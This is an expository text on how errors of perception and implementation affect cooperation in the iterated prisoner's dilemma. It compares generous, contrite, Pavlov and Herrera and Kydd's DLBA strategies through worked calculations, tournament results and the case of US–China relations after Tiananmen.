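| After Ben cooperated (p') | 1 − ε(1 − g) | 1 − ε |
| After Ben defected (q') | g + ε(1 − g) | g + ε(1 − 2g) |

The right-hand column also covers implementation errors that the player making them doesn't notice. GTFT doesn't depend on the player's own last move, so Ana's next move is the same whether or not she knows what she did.

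### How often two generous players cooperate

Let s be the long-run share of rounds in which each of two GTFT players cooperates. Ana's partner cooperated last round with probability s and defected with probability 1 − s, so she cooperates this round with probability p's + q'(1 − s). In the long run that must equal s, which gives

s = q'/(1 − p' + q')

Pavlov also depends on the player's own last move, so it needs a longer calculation. El Seidy and colleagues treat the four outcomes R, S, T and P as the states of a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. They multiply the two players' response probabilities to get the probabilities of moving from any outcome to any other. They use these transition probabilities to find the share of rounds the pair spends in each outcome, then weight the payoffs by those shares.

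Two Pavlov players' moves match in a round if both follow the rule correctly or both get it wrong, whatever happened in the previous round. The probability of a match is therefore (1 − ε)² + ε², or 0.905 at ε = 0.05. Each player cooperates with probability 0.95 after a match and 0.05 after a mismatch, so the cooperation rate is 0.905 × 0.95 + 0.095 × 0.05, or about 86.5%.

The figures below are original calculations. They assume errors in both directions, a relationship that lasts indefinitely and players who never misread their own moves.

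| Cooperation rate | Perception, ε = 0.05 | Implementation, ε = 0.05 | Perception, ε = 0.20 | Implementation, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT with g = 1/3 | 91.7% | 87.5% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Pavlov | 86.5% | 86.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| CTFT | 50% | 90.9% | 50% | 71.4% |
| TFT | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GTFT does better under perception errors than under implementation errors because a misread parcel still arrives, while an implementation error loses a parcel. The players intend to cooperate equally often under both kinds of error, 91.7% of the time, because in each case there is a 5% chance that Ben responds to the opposite of the move Ana intended.

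That advantage requires payoffs to depend on the actual moves. If they depended on the perceived moves instead, each GTFT player would gain 3 in the 87.5% of rounds in which it saw its partner cooperate and lose 1 in the 91.7% in which it cooperated itself. It would average 3 × 0.875 − 0.917, or about 1.71 a round, slightly less than the 1.75 it earns under implementation errors.

The composition of the population also matters. In *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Correlated Noisy Payoffs*, Evans and Sesmero (2021) follow Ioannou in regarding perception errors as more harmful than implementation errors. They reason that implementation errors, unlike perception errors, make even unconditional defectors cooperate occasionally, which can help cooperation get started. The table leaves out this effect because it compares pairs who already use the same rule.

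CTFT's cooperation rate under implementation errors is 1/(1 + 2ε), which is close to 1 − 2ε when errors are rare, because each error causes two defections, the mistaken one and the punishment for it. Pavlov's rate falls by about 3ε because either kind of error causes three defections. Other pairings can be more sensitive to errors. El Seidy and colleagues report a disturbance five times the error rate when Pavlov meets a strategy that defects only after its partner has exploited it.

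### Why contrition cannot replace generosity

CTFT has the highest rate in the table under implementation errors and ties for the lowest under perception errors. When all errors are perception errors, a CTFT player always considers itself in good standing, so it defects exactly when it believes its partner has just defected, as TFT does.

A player who expects only implementation errors can reasonably be less generous. CTFT, which never forgives at random, cooperates more than GTFT with g = 1/3 when these are the only errors. But if the errors turn out to be perception errors, a player who gave up generosity has no way to restore cooperation. Adding contrition to GTFT doesn't help in that case either, because a player who always believes itself innocent never acts contritely. Generosity works against both kinds of error because it doesn't require the players to agree on who defected first.

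### How much generosity is enough

The first small amount of forgiveness does most of the work. With ε = 0.05 the formulas give:

| g | Perception errors | Implementation errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% |
| 1/3 | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| 0.6 | 96.9% | 92.2% |

The second row is a TFT that cooperates 10% of the time when it would otherwise defect. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar use this version to illustrate generosity in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, and they credit Axelrod with suggesting in 1984 that a player should be somewhat more cooperative than its partner. Under perception errors, raising the forgiveness rate from zero to 10% increases cooperation by 26 percentage points, while raising it from a third to 60% adds only 5.

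These long-run rates overstate the damage in a short relationship, because two TFT players start by cooperating and errors take time to bring them down to 50%. With w = 0.95 and 5% of moves misread, they cooperate in about 67% of their expected rounds, compared with about 93% for GTFT with g = 1/3. With 1% of moves misread, the figures are 86% and 98%. Generosity is still better, but a pair that expects few errors and few rounds loses much less by using TFT.

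The direction of the errors affects TFT more than GTFT. If players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse, q' is g and the cooperation rate becomes g/(g + ε(1 − g)). TFT's cooperation rate then falls from 50% to zero, because mutual defection never ends if no one mistakes defection for cooperation. GTFT with g = 1/3 still cooperates 90.9% of the time when ε = 0.05 and 71.4% when ε = 0.20. Ana and Ben may therefore need some forgiveness even if they can't tell the direction of their errors.

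### The deterrence limit

Suppose that Ben is considering whether to keep his parcel this month. He saves c. Ana's chance of cooperating next month falls from p' to q', and under either kind of error the difference is

p' − q' = (1 − g)(1 − 2ε)

Next month arrives with probability w, and her cooperation is worth b to him. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as bw(1 − g)(1 − 2ε) is at least c, which means that

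g ≤ 1 − c/(bw(1 − 2ε))

One comparison is enough because each GTFT move depends only on the previous round. Ben's move this month affects Ana's move next month but none of her later moves, so if defecting once benefits him, defecting every month does too.

In the running example, the limit is about 0.65 without errors, 0.61 at ε = 0.05 and 0.42 at ε = 0.20. Above an error rate of about 32%, even TFT fails to deter defection, because Ana's response depends too little on what Ben did. The limit is lower with Axelrod's payoffs. A defector gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round unless the partner forgives the defection, so g cannot exceed 1/3 even when errors are very rare and the relationship is very long.

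Frequent errors therefore increase the need for forgiveness but reduce the amount that is safe. Suppose Ana sets g = 0.5. At an error rate of 5%, a defection that saves Ben 1 reduces his expected payoff next month by 1.28, so he cooperates. At 20% the reduction is only 0.86, and he would do better to stop sending parcels altogether. With g = 1/3 the expected reduction is 1.71 at 5% and 1.14 at 20%, so he cooperates at both rates, though the margin is small at 20%. Someone unsure of the error rate should choose g for the highest rate they consider plausible. According to the figures above, this loses little cooperation if errors turn out to be rarer.

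If Ana forgives at exactly the limit, Ben is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which makes generosity an exact equilibrium. If she forgives less often, his best response is to cooperate unconditionally.

### How generous populations can unravel

That best response leads to a remaining objection to GTFT, which concerns what can happen after GTFT prevails. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1992 that when players make random errors, GTFT rather than TFT finally prevails in a model where successful strategies grow more common.

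Without errors, GTFT players and unconditional cooperators behave identically towards each other, so chance alone can make the unconditional cooperators more common. Once few players retaliate, defectors can spread. Biologists call this indirect invasion, because defectors could not have invaded the original population without this drift. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?*, identify the same kind of drift as a weakness of TFT.

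With errors, GTFT populations can break down even without chance. The table gives the long-run payoff of each row strategy against each column strategy in the running example, with g = 1/3 and misreadings in 5% of rounds.

| | Against GTFT | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| GTFT | 1.83 | 2.03 |
| Always cooperate | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Always defect | 1.10 | 3.00 |

A defector who enters a population of GTFT players earns 1.10 while they earn 1.83, so defection does not spread. An unconditional cooperator earns 1.90 because it never responds to a defection with another, which would prolong the conflict. Unconditional cooperation spreads until about two thirds of the population uses it, when it earns no more than GTFT. But defectors already earn the most once unconditional cooperators pass about 44% of the population.

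Changing g doesn't solve the problem. For any g below the deterrence limit (assuming w is close to 1), selection produces a mixture of GTFT and unconditional cooperators that defectors can invade. As defectors eliminate the unconditional cooperators, GTFT may recover and the cycle may begin again, or cooperation may collapse, depending on which other strategies appear.

Pavlov avoids this route. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, the two players' moves differ, so it keeps defecting until another error occurs. Unconditional cooperators therefore do badly among Pavlov players. This exploitation of players who never retaliate protects a Pavlov population, but some people would not want it in a rule they have to live by.

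Indirect invasion is a greater danger where people copy whoever seems to be doing best, because leniency will do best for a time and the people who still retaliate will look like the ones causing trouble. It isn't a concern for two friends who have settled on their rules, since there is no population to invade.

### When actions are hidden

So far the chance of misreading has been a fixed number. In the computer tournament reported in *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991), misreading came from random shocks to the payoffs, which prevented players from working out what their partners had done. TFT performed rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective.

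Evans and Sesmero, who build on this work, explain how such shocks produce misjudgments. Suppose Ana has sent her parcel, and luck adds anything from −2 to 2 to her payoff for the month, with every value equally likely. Her payoff will be between 0 and 4 if Ben cooperated, and between −3 and 1 if he defected. If it is below 0, she knows he defected, and if it is above 1, she knows he cooperated. She can't tell if it is between 0 and 1, a range Evans and Sesmero call the region of uncertainty. This region would disappear if luck never moved her payoff by more than 1 in either direction.

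Ana has to decide how to judge doubtful cases. If she draws the line in the middle, at 0.5, she misjudges 12.5% of Ben's cooperative moves and 12.5% of his defections. Two players who both do this and use GTFT with g = 1/3 cooperate 83.3% of the time. If she treats a month as a defection only when the result is below 0, she never accuses Ben wrongly, but she misses a quarter of his defections. Two players who combine this lenient line with plain TFT cooperate all the time, provided they adjust the line for their own last move. A defection also lowers Ben's expected payoff next month by 2.14, compared with 1.43 under the first arrangement.

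The lenient line is better because Ana forgives only when there is real doubt, while under GTFT she forgives a third of all observed defections, including ones she can prove. The perfect result depends on shocks with a fixed maximum. In a later paper Bendor assumed normally distributed shocks, so even a cooperative partner can occasionally leave Ana with a terrible month. Any line that deters defection will then sometimes punish a cooperator, so some forgiveness beyond the line is still useful. The comparison still suggests that a player who can judge the strength of the evidence should forgive more when it is weak, rather than use the same g every time.

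Information about the partner's luck can narrow the doubtful range. In Evans and Sesmero's model, each player also learns whether the other's payoff was above or below a benchmark the player chose. If Ana and Ben farm in the same valley, their luck tends to move together, so a month when Ben does well and Ana does badly suggests that he defected. Evans and Sesmero's laboratory experiment, in which another round followed with probability 0.9, compared uncorrelated shocks with positive and negative correlations of 0.4 and 0.9. Stronger correlation tended to reduce mistaken inferences, but on average it did not raise cooperation. It helped pairs in which both players had opened with cooperation, but it hurt pairs in which both had opened with defection because it exposed defections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

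### Generosity in small amounts

The sociologist Peter Kollock reached a similar conclusion about generosity from computer simulations in 1993. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) summarises his claim that a generous and forgiving strategy is more successful than "an eye for an eye" when there is a non-trivial chance that one party misperceives the other's contribution. Bendor, Kramer and Swistak (1996) replied in *Cooperation Under Uncertainty* that much of what was true in Kollock's paper was not new. Their complaint is partly about priority, and Bendor's tournament had supported generosity two years before Kollock's paper.

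Kollock objected to the standard prisoner's dilemma because it offers only two choices, whereas people can usually cooperate to varying degrees. Van Lange and colleagues use a rule for graded cooperation, tit-for-tat plus one, which they trace to him. The player returns what it received plus one unit.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each send up to ten jars a month and normally send all ten. One month four of Ben's jars break in the post and Ana receives six. Under plain TFT, she sends six the next month, he sends six the month after, and the shortfall passes back and forth indefinitely. If each instead sends one more jar than they last received, up to ten, she sends seven, he then sends eight, she sends nine, and in the fifth month both send ten again. In total, they send six fewer jars because of retaliation. Unlike GTFT, this rule needs no random choice, and it repairs a small shortfall faster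 than a large one.

Van Lange and colleagues also say that such results depend on which strategies a simulation includes, and that most simulations include variants of reciprocity. If real partners are more exploitative than that, generosity could produce less cooperation than strict TFT. Adding only one unit limits how much such a partner can take. Ana adds one jar to whatever Ben sends, so he could send nine every month and still receive ten. If he sends eight, she sends nine, and her next parcel shrinks by one more jar for each further jar he withholds.

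## Choosing a rule when the two sides disagree about the past

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) leaves the end of a quarrel to chance. A government would find it hard to tell its public that it had decided at random whether to answer an attack. Herrera and Kydd looked for rules under which retaliation stops after a definite sequence of events, even if neither side ever admits to starting the quarrel.

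### Three rules for ending a quarrel

Each rule determines a player's move from the payoffs that player received in the last two rounds. In the model, payoffs depend on perceived moves, so a player's payoffs are also its record of what it believes happened.

Tit for Two Tats (TF2T), which is older than the study, retaliates only if the partner seems to have defected twice in a row. Cooperate After Mutual Punishment (CAMP) retaliates if the player cooperated last round and the partner seemed to defect (the sucker's payoff), but it cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. Don't Look Back in Anger (DLBA) also retaliates after the sucker's payoff, unless the player received the temptation payoff in the round before that. If mutual defection follows a sucker's payoff, DLBA waits for a second round of mutual defection before it cooperates.

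| Payoff two rounds ago | Payoff last round | TF2T | CAMP | DLBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | T or R | C | C | C |
| T or R | P | C | C | C |
| P | P | D | C | C |
| S | P | D | C | D |
| T | S | C | D | C |
| R | S | C | D | D |
| P or S | S | D | D | D |

Suppose Ana and Ben both use DLBA, and Ana misreads Ben's cooperation in round 1.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's move | C | D | C | C |
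| Ana's payoff, as she sees it | S | T | S | R |
| Ben's move | C* | C | D | C |
| Ben's payoff, as he sees it | R | S | T | R |

Up to round 3, play is the same as in the quarrel that traps two TFT or CTFT players. By then, as Ana sees it, Ben has cheated her, she has punished him, and he has cheated her again. But her last two payoffs are T and S, so under DLBA she cooperates instead of punishing him again. Ben has just received T, so he cooperates too, although each still believes that the other started the quarrel.

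The misreading prevents two cooperative moves, compared with three under Pavlov. After a slip, two DLBA players make the same moves as two CTFT players. If Ben slips in round 1, Ana punishes him in round 2. Ben has then received T followed by S, so he cooperates in round 3. The exception for T followed by S therefore has the same effect as contrition, without requiring labels of good and bad standing.

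DLBA recovers from any single error, including one that happens during a recovery. A misreading drops out of a player's memory after two rounds, and from then on the two players' records agree. Two rounds of play can go 16 ways, and following the table from any of them leads back to mutual cooperation within three rounds. The strategy of Yi and colleagues also has a two-round memory, but it cannot end alternating retaliation without another error.

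Tit for two tats ignores a single misreading, so the pair loses nothing. But if errors cluster and both players see two defections in a row, both keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident.

Two CAMP players escape from mutual defection after one round, but a misreading leaves them alternating like TFT players. Herrera and Kydd acknowledge this and note that further noise can end the cycle. If errors only ever turn cooperation into defection, however, only a slip by the player whose turn it is to cooperate will end it. Another misreading would not help, because a CAMP player cooperates after both T and P.

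### The tournament

Herrera and Kydd entered nine strategies. Six never defect first on purpose: CTFT, GTFT (which they call Probabilistic Tit for Tat, with g = 0.05), TF2T, CAMP, DLBA and Grim Trigger, which defects forever after one perceived defection. The other three are predators. One always defects, one alternates between cooperation and defection, and one plays TFT but defects at random 5% of the time to test whether the other player can be exploited.

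Every strategy played every other strategy and itself in 50 games of 200 rounds, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1. The average scores then determined how each strategy's share of the population changed over 1,000 generations. Strategies that scored close to the leader grew and those further behind shrank, with the weakest losing 3% of its share per generation. No strategy could fall below 0.1% of the population, and no new strategies could appear.

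Herrera and Kydd varied the rates of slips and misreadings independently from 0 to 15% in steps of one percentage point, giving 256 combinations. Both kinds of error turned cooperation into defection, never the reverse. The table shows some of the scores when both rates were 10%.

| | Against itself | Against DLBA | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFT | 2.17 | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| GTFT (g = 0.05) | 2.52 | 3.86 | 1.95 |
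| TF2T | 3.53 | 3.89 | 1.99 |
| CAMP | 3.46 | 3.98 | 1.52 |
| DLBA | 3.89 | 3.89 | 1.67 |
| Always defect | 2.00 | 3.18 | 2.00 |

These scores are easier to judge as cooperation rates. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, plus 2 for each player in every round. A player sees only 90% of its partner's cooperative moves for what they are, so each is worth 3.6 on average. If both players cooperate at rate x, each therefore scores

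2 + 3.6x − x = 2 + 2.6x

A score of 2.17 means that two CTFT players cooperated in only about 7% of rounds. Two DLBA players cooperated in about 73%. No pair could exceed 90%, a score of 4.34, because one in ten intended cooperations fails.

DLBA ended as the most common strategy in 230 of the 256 combinations. TF2T won 24, all with slip rates of 6% or less and misreading rates of 9% or less, where clusters of errors are rarer. CAMP won two of the noisiest combinations. CTFT won none, even when there were no misreadings.

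DLBA is rarely the sole winner. When each type of error occurs 10% of the time, CAMP earns 3.98 against DLBA, slightly more than DLBA earns against itself, so CAMP can grow in a population that is mostly DLBA. TF2T also survived in significant numbers. It is useful against constant defectors but easy to exploit, because a partner who defects every other round never triggers its retaliation. The alternating strategy scored 4.28 against TF2T, the highest score in the tournament.

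DLBA's main weakness is that a constant defector can exploit it. After two rounds of mutual defection, DLBA tries cooperating again and the defector takes advantage, which happens every third round if there are no errors. The defector scored 3.18 against DLBA but only 2.03 against TF2T, which soon stops cooperating with it. In the running example, Ana would lose a third of a unit per month on average and Ben would gain one unit. This loss is acceptable if most partners want to cooperate, but TF2T and CTFT are better choices for a player who expects mainly defectors.

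### How much the settings matter

GTFT's poor result owes a great deal to the choice of g = 0.05. Its score against itself can be calculated for any g. Let x again be the rate at which each of two GTFT players actually cooperates. Ana sees Ben cooperate with probability 0.9x, and she forgives a share g of the rest, so she intends to cooperate with probability

0.9x + g(1 − 0.9x)

She carries out 90% of those intentions. Her actual cooperation rate must also equal x, which gives

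x = 0.9g/(1 − 0.81(1 − g))

With g = 0.05, x is about 0.195 and the score is 2 + 2.6 × 0.195 = 2.51. This is close to the tournament's 2.52, so the formula describes the simulation well. With g = 1/3, x rises to about 0.652 and the score to 3.70. GTFT would then score higher in self-play than TF2T and CAMP do, and come within 0.2 of DLBA's score.

This extra forgiveness is reasonably safe, because in this setting a player gains nothing by defecting against GTFT unless g exceeds about 0.66. A constant defector would receive cooperation in 30% of rounds and leave GTFT with a payoff of 1.70, about the same as DLBA's 1.67.

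The similarity arises because GTFT with g = 1/3 loses an average of two cooperative moves after a misreading, and DLBA loses exactly two. When a GTFT player misreads its partner, it retaliates with probability 2/3, the partner answers that retaliation with probability 2/3, and so on. If no further error intervenes, the expected number of defections is 2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + …, which is 2. DLBA does better after a slip, when two DLBA players lose two cooperative moves in total and two GTFT players lose an average of three.

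So DLBA keeps an advantage over a sensibly generous GTFT, but the advantage is much smaller than in the published scores. Whether GTFT with g = 1/3 would win the evolutionary contest also depends on its scores against the other eight strategies, so finding out would require running the tournament again.

If players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse, two CTFT players eventually stop cooperating altogether, just as two TFT players do. Constant defectors also lose a benefit they would get from two-way errors, because nobody mistakes their defection for cooperation and rewards it.

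Signorino's *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty* (1996) examined errors in each direction and found that they affect strategies very differently. Accidental cooperation can get forgiving strategies out of endless defection or badly timed retaliation, but it also exposes them to exploitation. Adding it to Herrera and Kydd's tournament could therefore help both CTFT and the predators.

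Finally, whether a partner who understands DLBA's rule can exploit it depends on the payoffs. Suppose Ben cooperates while Ana is punishing him, defects in the next two rounds, and then repeats the pattern. Ana forgives the first defection because she received T in the round before, and she retaliates only after the second. Over three rounds Ben receives T twice and S once. With Herrera and Kydd's payoffs he averages 4.33, less than the 5 he would get by cooperating, and in the running example he averages 1.67 instead of 2. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), he averages 3.33, more than the 3 he would get by cooperating. In a donation game he also does better than by cooperating whenever b is less than twice c. None of the nine entrants played this way, so the tournament could not have revealed the problem even with different payoffs.

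### Tournaments without misreadings

CTFT has performed much better when implementation errors are the only errors. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) reused the 63 strategies from Axelrod's second tournament and reversed 1% of intended moves. They tested four more strategies against them: CTFT, GTFT with g = 0.1, Pavlov, and a generous version of Pavlov.

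GTFT scored higher than all 63 original strategies, and CTFT scored higher than all but five. Pavlov scored lower than 55 of the originals, and adding generosity helped it only a little. When Wu and Axelrod added these four strategies to the original 63 and varied the error rate from 0.1% to 10%, GTFT scored slightly higher than CTFT at the lower rates and slightly lower above 1%.

Successful strategies then spread over 2,000 simulated generations, with a 1% error rate. GTFT did well early but faded. CTFT was leading by generation 1,000 and eventually made up 97% of the population. Both versions of Pavlov had fallen below one in a million by generation 100.

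Wu and Axelrod explain the change by noting that contrition corrects only a player's own errors. If a TFT player errs against a CTFT player, the CTFT player retaliates, and the two keep retaliating in turn until another error occurs. Many of the original strategies, which were not designed for noise, could not correct their own errors, so generosity was valuable. As those strategies died out, CTFT increasingly met partners that could correct their own errors, and it no longer needed to correct errors for them. Axelrod, who reprinted the article in his book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, attributes Pavlov's failure to the variety of opponents it faced.

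According to Herrera and Kydd, Signorino's simulations also favoured CTFT, which came to dominate evolving populations when slips only turned cooperation into defection. Surprisingly, CTFT won none of the tournaments that Herrera and Kydd ran without misreadings.

DLBA's advantage probably comes from its games with partners that use other rules. In an original calculation with 10% slips, no misreadings and Herrera and Kydd's one-way errors, two CTFT players cooperate about 82% of the time, as do two DLBA players. If Ben uses TFT and slips in round 1, a DLBA player punishes him in round 2 and he defects in return in round 3. By then the DLBA player has received T and then S, so both cooperate in round 4. DLBA can therefore repair a TFT player's mistake, which CTFT cannot do. Two of the nine entrants, GTFT with g = 0.05 and the TFT player that sometimes cheats, behave almost exactly like TFT.

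Wu and Axelrod's tournament did not include DLBA or CAMP, which Herrera and Kydd introduced almost three decades later. Its results show that CTFT does well against the strategies in that tournament, but they don't rule out a strategy that does better.

Even without noise, a ranking can depend heavily on which strategies take part. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code for the 63 strategies and ran the original tournament 25,000 times. TFT won about 63% of the runs. Most of the others went to Otto Borufsen's entry, a version of TFT with added rules for escaping both mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Knight and colleagues found that the original field especially favoured TFT, and that several lesser-known entries did well in more varied fields and under noise.

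The open-source library Axelrod-Python is a convenient way to test a strategy. According to Axelrod-Python's *Include noise*, the noise option reverses moves after the players deliver them, so it simulates implementation errors. A strategy that does well with this option may still fail when a player misreads a move.

### When strategies can evolve

Herrera and Kydd chose their nine strategies by hand, whereas Ioannou, in *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, used a computer to generate strategies. Each strategy was an automaton, a simple machine with up to eight internal states. Each state determines the player's move and which state follows each possible move by the partner.

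Ioannou started with 30 random automata, which played one another for 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. The 20 highest scorers survived into the next generation, and slightly altered copies of successful automata replaced the other ten. He ran each experiment 30 times and recorded which type had prevailed after 500 generations. The table shows how many of the 30 runs unconditional defection won.

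| Error rate | Both errors, each at this rate | Perception errors only | Implementation errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3% | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 4% | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 25 |

Unconditional defection won half the runs when both error rates were 2%. With only one type of error, it won half the runs at a perception error rate between 3.8% and 3.9%, or at an implementation error rate of 5.3%. Ioannou suggests that the threshold is lower with both errors because two sources of uncertainty add more randomness. Much of the difference may arise simply because the two error rates add up. When both are 2%, a tit-for-tat player makes the wrong reply 3.92% of the time, which is close to the threshold for perception errors alone.

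Perception errors do more damage than implementation errors, partly because only implementation errors can make an unconditional defector cooperate. The defector also benefits when a partner mistakes its defection for cooperation. For this reason, average payoffs were lower with perception errors alone than with both kinds of error at the same rate.

As errors increased, the surviving automata also became less forgiving and more likely to defect after their partner cooperated. Ioannou argues that noise makes such exploitation harder to detect. Herrera and Kydd reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With both error rates at 10%, DLBA won their tournament, while unconditional defection won 27 of Ioannou's 30 runs.

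Several differences could account for this. Axelrod's payoffs make exploitation more attractive than Herrera and Kydd's do. Players could mistake defection for cooperation in Ioannou's model but not in Herrera and Kydd's. Ioannou's populations also started at random and constantly produced new, often poorly designed strategies that defectors could exploit. In further simulations with more mutation, unconditional defection did even better.

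Ioannou's automata also could not respond to their own implementation errors. The next state depends on the current state and the partner's observed move, so an automaton that defects by mistake continues as if it had cooperated. CTFT and DLBA both require a player to know what it actually did, so neither could appear in full in these populations. The results show what can happen when defectors keep arriving and players don't take their own mistakes into account, but not that CTFT or DLBA would lose under the same conditions.

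### Tiananmen

Herrera and Kydd apply their analysis to relations between the United States and China after the Chinese army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The two governments agreed that the army had cleared protesters from the square but disagreed about who had wronged whom.

Records of the Chinese leadership's deliberations show officials blaming the West, especially the United States, for stirring up the protests to overthrow the Communist Party. In the model's terms, they saw an unprovoked American defection. The American government saw an unprovoked attack on a peaceful domestic movement for democracy. Some of these statements may have been more expedient than sincere, but that doesn't matter for a rule such as DLBA, which doesn't depend on who was really to blame.

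On 5 June President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military visits. Congress added restrictions on export financing and satellite launches. Bush also wanted to limit the damage, and he soon sent his national security adviser to Beijing in secret. In 1993 President Clinton tied China's favourable trade status to its record on human rights. China did not give way, and it made a show of arresting activists around the time of a contentious American visit in 1994. Clinton dropped the condition that May, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Neither government has apologised or accepted the other's account.

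The case shows that two states can resume cooperation without agreeing on who was to blame. It is also hard to reconcile with CTFT, which would have required one side to accept punishment as deserved. It doesn't show that the United States followed DLBA, because a government using GTFT or CAMP might also have punished China for a while and then stopped. To tell these rules apart, we would need to know what each government thought the other had done in each round. We would also need to know how long a round lasts, since five years of sanctions could be one round or several.

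Washington may also have given up because the sanctions were not working, or because trade with China had become more valuable. Herrera and Kydd consider one alternative, in which a government facing unusual domestic pressure openly breaks the rules and accepts a penalty. They reject it because China never conceded that it had defected, but they say they lack the space to examine others. They also chose a case in which cooperation resumed, so we can't infer from it how often such disputes end this way. They describe the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as one in which the two sides' accounts may still be moving apart.

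It is unclear whether cooperation is shallower when the two sides disagree about the past. Germany acknowledged its responsibility for the Second World War much more fully than Japan did, and it is now far more closely integrated with its neighbours. But France and West Germany had greatly improved their relations by the late 1950s, before West Germany began to examine its wartime crimes more thoroughly.

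## Checking incentives when each side has a private history

A rule can win a tournament even if a sensible player would abandon it partway through. Boerlijst and colleagues can check incentives state by state when players make implementation errors, because both players know which state they are in.

After a misreading, Ana and Ben may have different records of the game. Each knows their own moves and what they saw of the other's. Ana's best move depends on what Ben will do next, which depends on signals that only he has seen. With two possible signals per round, he could have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences after ten rounds. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, points out that working out the probability of each history is very complicated even for very simple strategies.

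### Why a trusted partner goes unpunished

Suppose both friends follow a trigger rule, cooperating until they see a defection and then defecting for good. Each misreads 5% of the other's moves, and the errors are independent.

Ana is certain that Ben follows the rule, so she knows that he will cooperate in round 1. If she sees a defection in that round, she must have misread him. Ben's next move depends on how he read her cooperation, and she puts the chance that he read it correctly at 95% whether she saw him cooperate or defect. Her signal therefore doesn't help her predict his next move.

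She should ignore the signal. When w = 0.95, her expected total from then on is about 13.9 if she ignores it and returns to the rule, but about 3.0 if she switches to defection, as the rule prescribes.

Ben can work this out too. If Ana ignores what she sees in round 1, he can keep his first parcel at no risk, and so can she. Round 2 then becomes the first round in which anyone expects cooperation, so the same argument applies to it and then to each later round, until no cooperation is left in any round.

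*Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) shows that this trigger rule is not an equilibrium if both players are certain to start by cooperating and their errors are independent. Matsushima had proved a broader result in 1991. According to *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017), Matsushima showed that constant defection is the only equilibrium without randomisation when signals are independent and strategies ignore any part of a player's private history that has no bearing on payoffs.

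A public record avoids the problem even when it is wrong. Suppose the courier's page falsely shows that Ben posted nothing, and both friends have agreed to withhold next month's parcel whenever the page shows a defection. Even if Ana is sure the page is wrong, she knows that Ben has seen it too and will withhold his parcel. Sending hers would only lower her payoff by 1, so she withholds it too.

Private signals can come close to this if the errors tend to coincide. Suppose each friend still misreads 5% of moves, but half of those errors happen in months when the same sorting office tore the labels off both parcels. When Ana sees a defection in round 1, there is now a 50% chance that Ben has seen one too. Under Bhaskar and Obara's conditions, the trigger rule can then be an equilibrium without randomisation, provided the relationship is neither too short nor too long. This is impossible with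 independent errors, however rare they are.

### Starting with some doubt

Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, showed that patient players can sustain almost full cooperation with private signals if the signals are nearly accurate and the payoffs meet a certain condition. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, describes this as the first efficiency result of its kind. Bhaskar and Obara later extended the approach to every prisoner's dilemma.

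In this version, each player chooses at random before the first round either to adopt the trigger rule, with high probability, or to defect from the start. Ana no longer knows for certain that Ben cooperated in round 1, so a bad signal might mean he has been defecting all along.

Let μ be Ana's belief that Ben is still cooperating. If she cooperates, her belief for the next round depends on what she sees:

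After seeing cooperation: μ(1 − ε)² / [μ(1 − ε) + (1 − μ)ε]

After seeing a defection: με(1 − ε) / [με + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)]

Each numerator contains a factor of 1 − ε for the chance that Ben has read her move correctly, because he will stop cooperating if he hasn't. With ε = 0.05 the formulas give:

| Ana's belief before the signal | After seeing cooperation | After seeing a defection |
|---|---|---|
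| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 89% | 94% | 28% |
| 94.7% | 94.7% | 46% |

The trigger rule fails in the top row. In the middle row, an 11% chance that Ben started by defecting is enough to make the signal useful. The bottom row shows where her belief settles after many good signals. A defection is informative then because Ben may have misread her in an earlier round and begun to punish her.

The starting probability must make each player indifferent between the trigger rule and constant defection, or neither would be willing to randomise. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.4, this probability is 89%. Cooperating is also worthwhile only when a player's belief is above 89%. Good signals keep Ana's belief above that threshold and a single bad one takes it below, so following the rule is always in her interest.

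The scheme breaks down if the continuation probability w is 0.95, as in the running example, instead of 0.4. Ana would then have so much to lose from ending cooperation that she would keep cooperating even if she saw only a 9% chance that Ben would too. After a long run of good signals, a bad one lowers that chance only to 46%, so she would not punish him. Long relationships usually help cooperation, but here they remove the incentive to punish.

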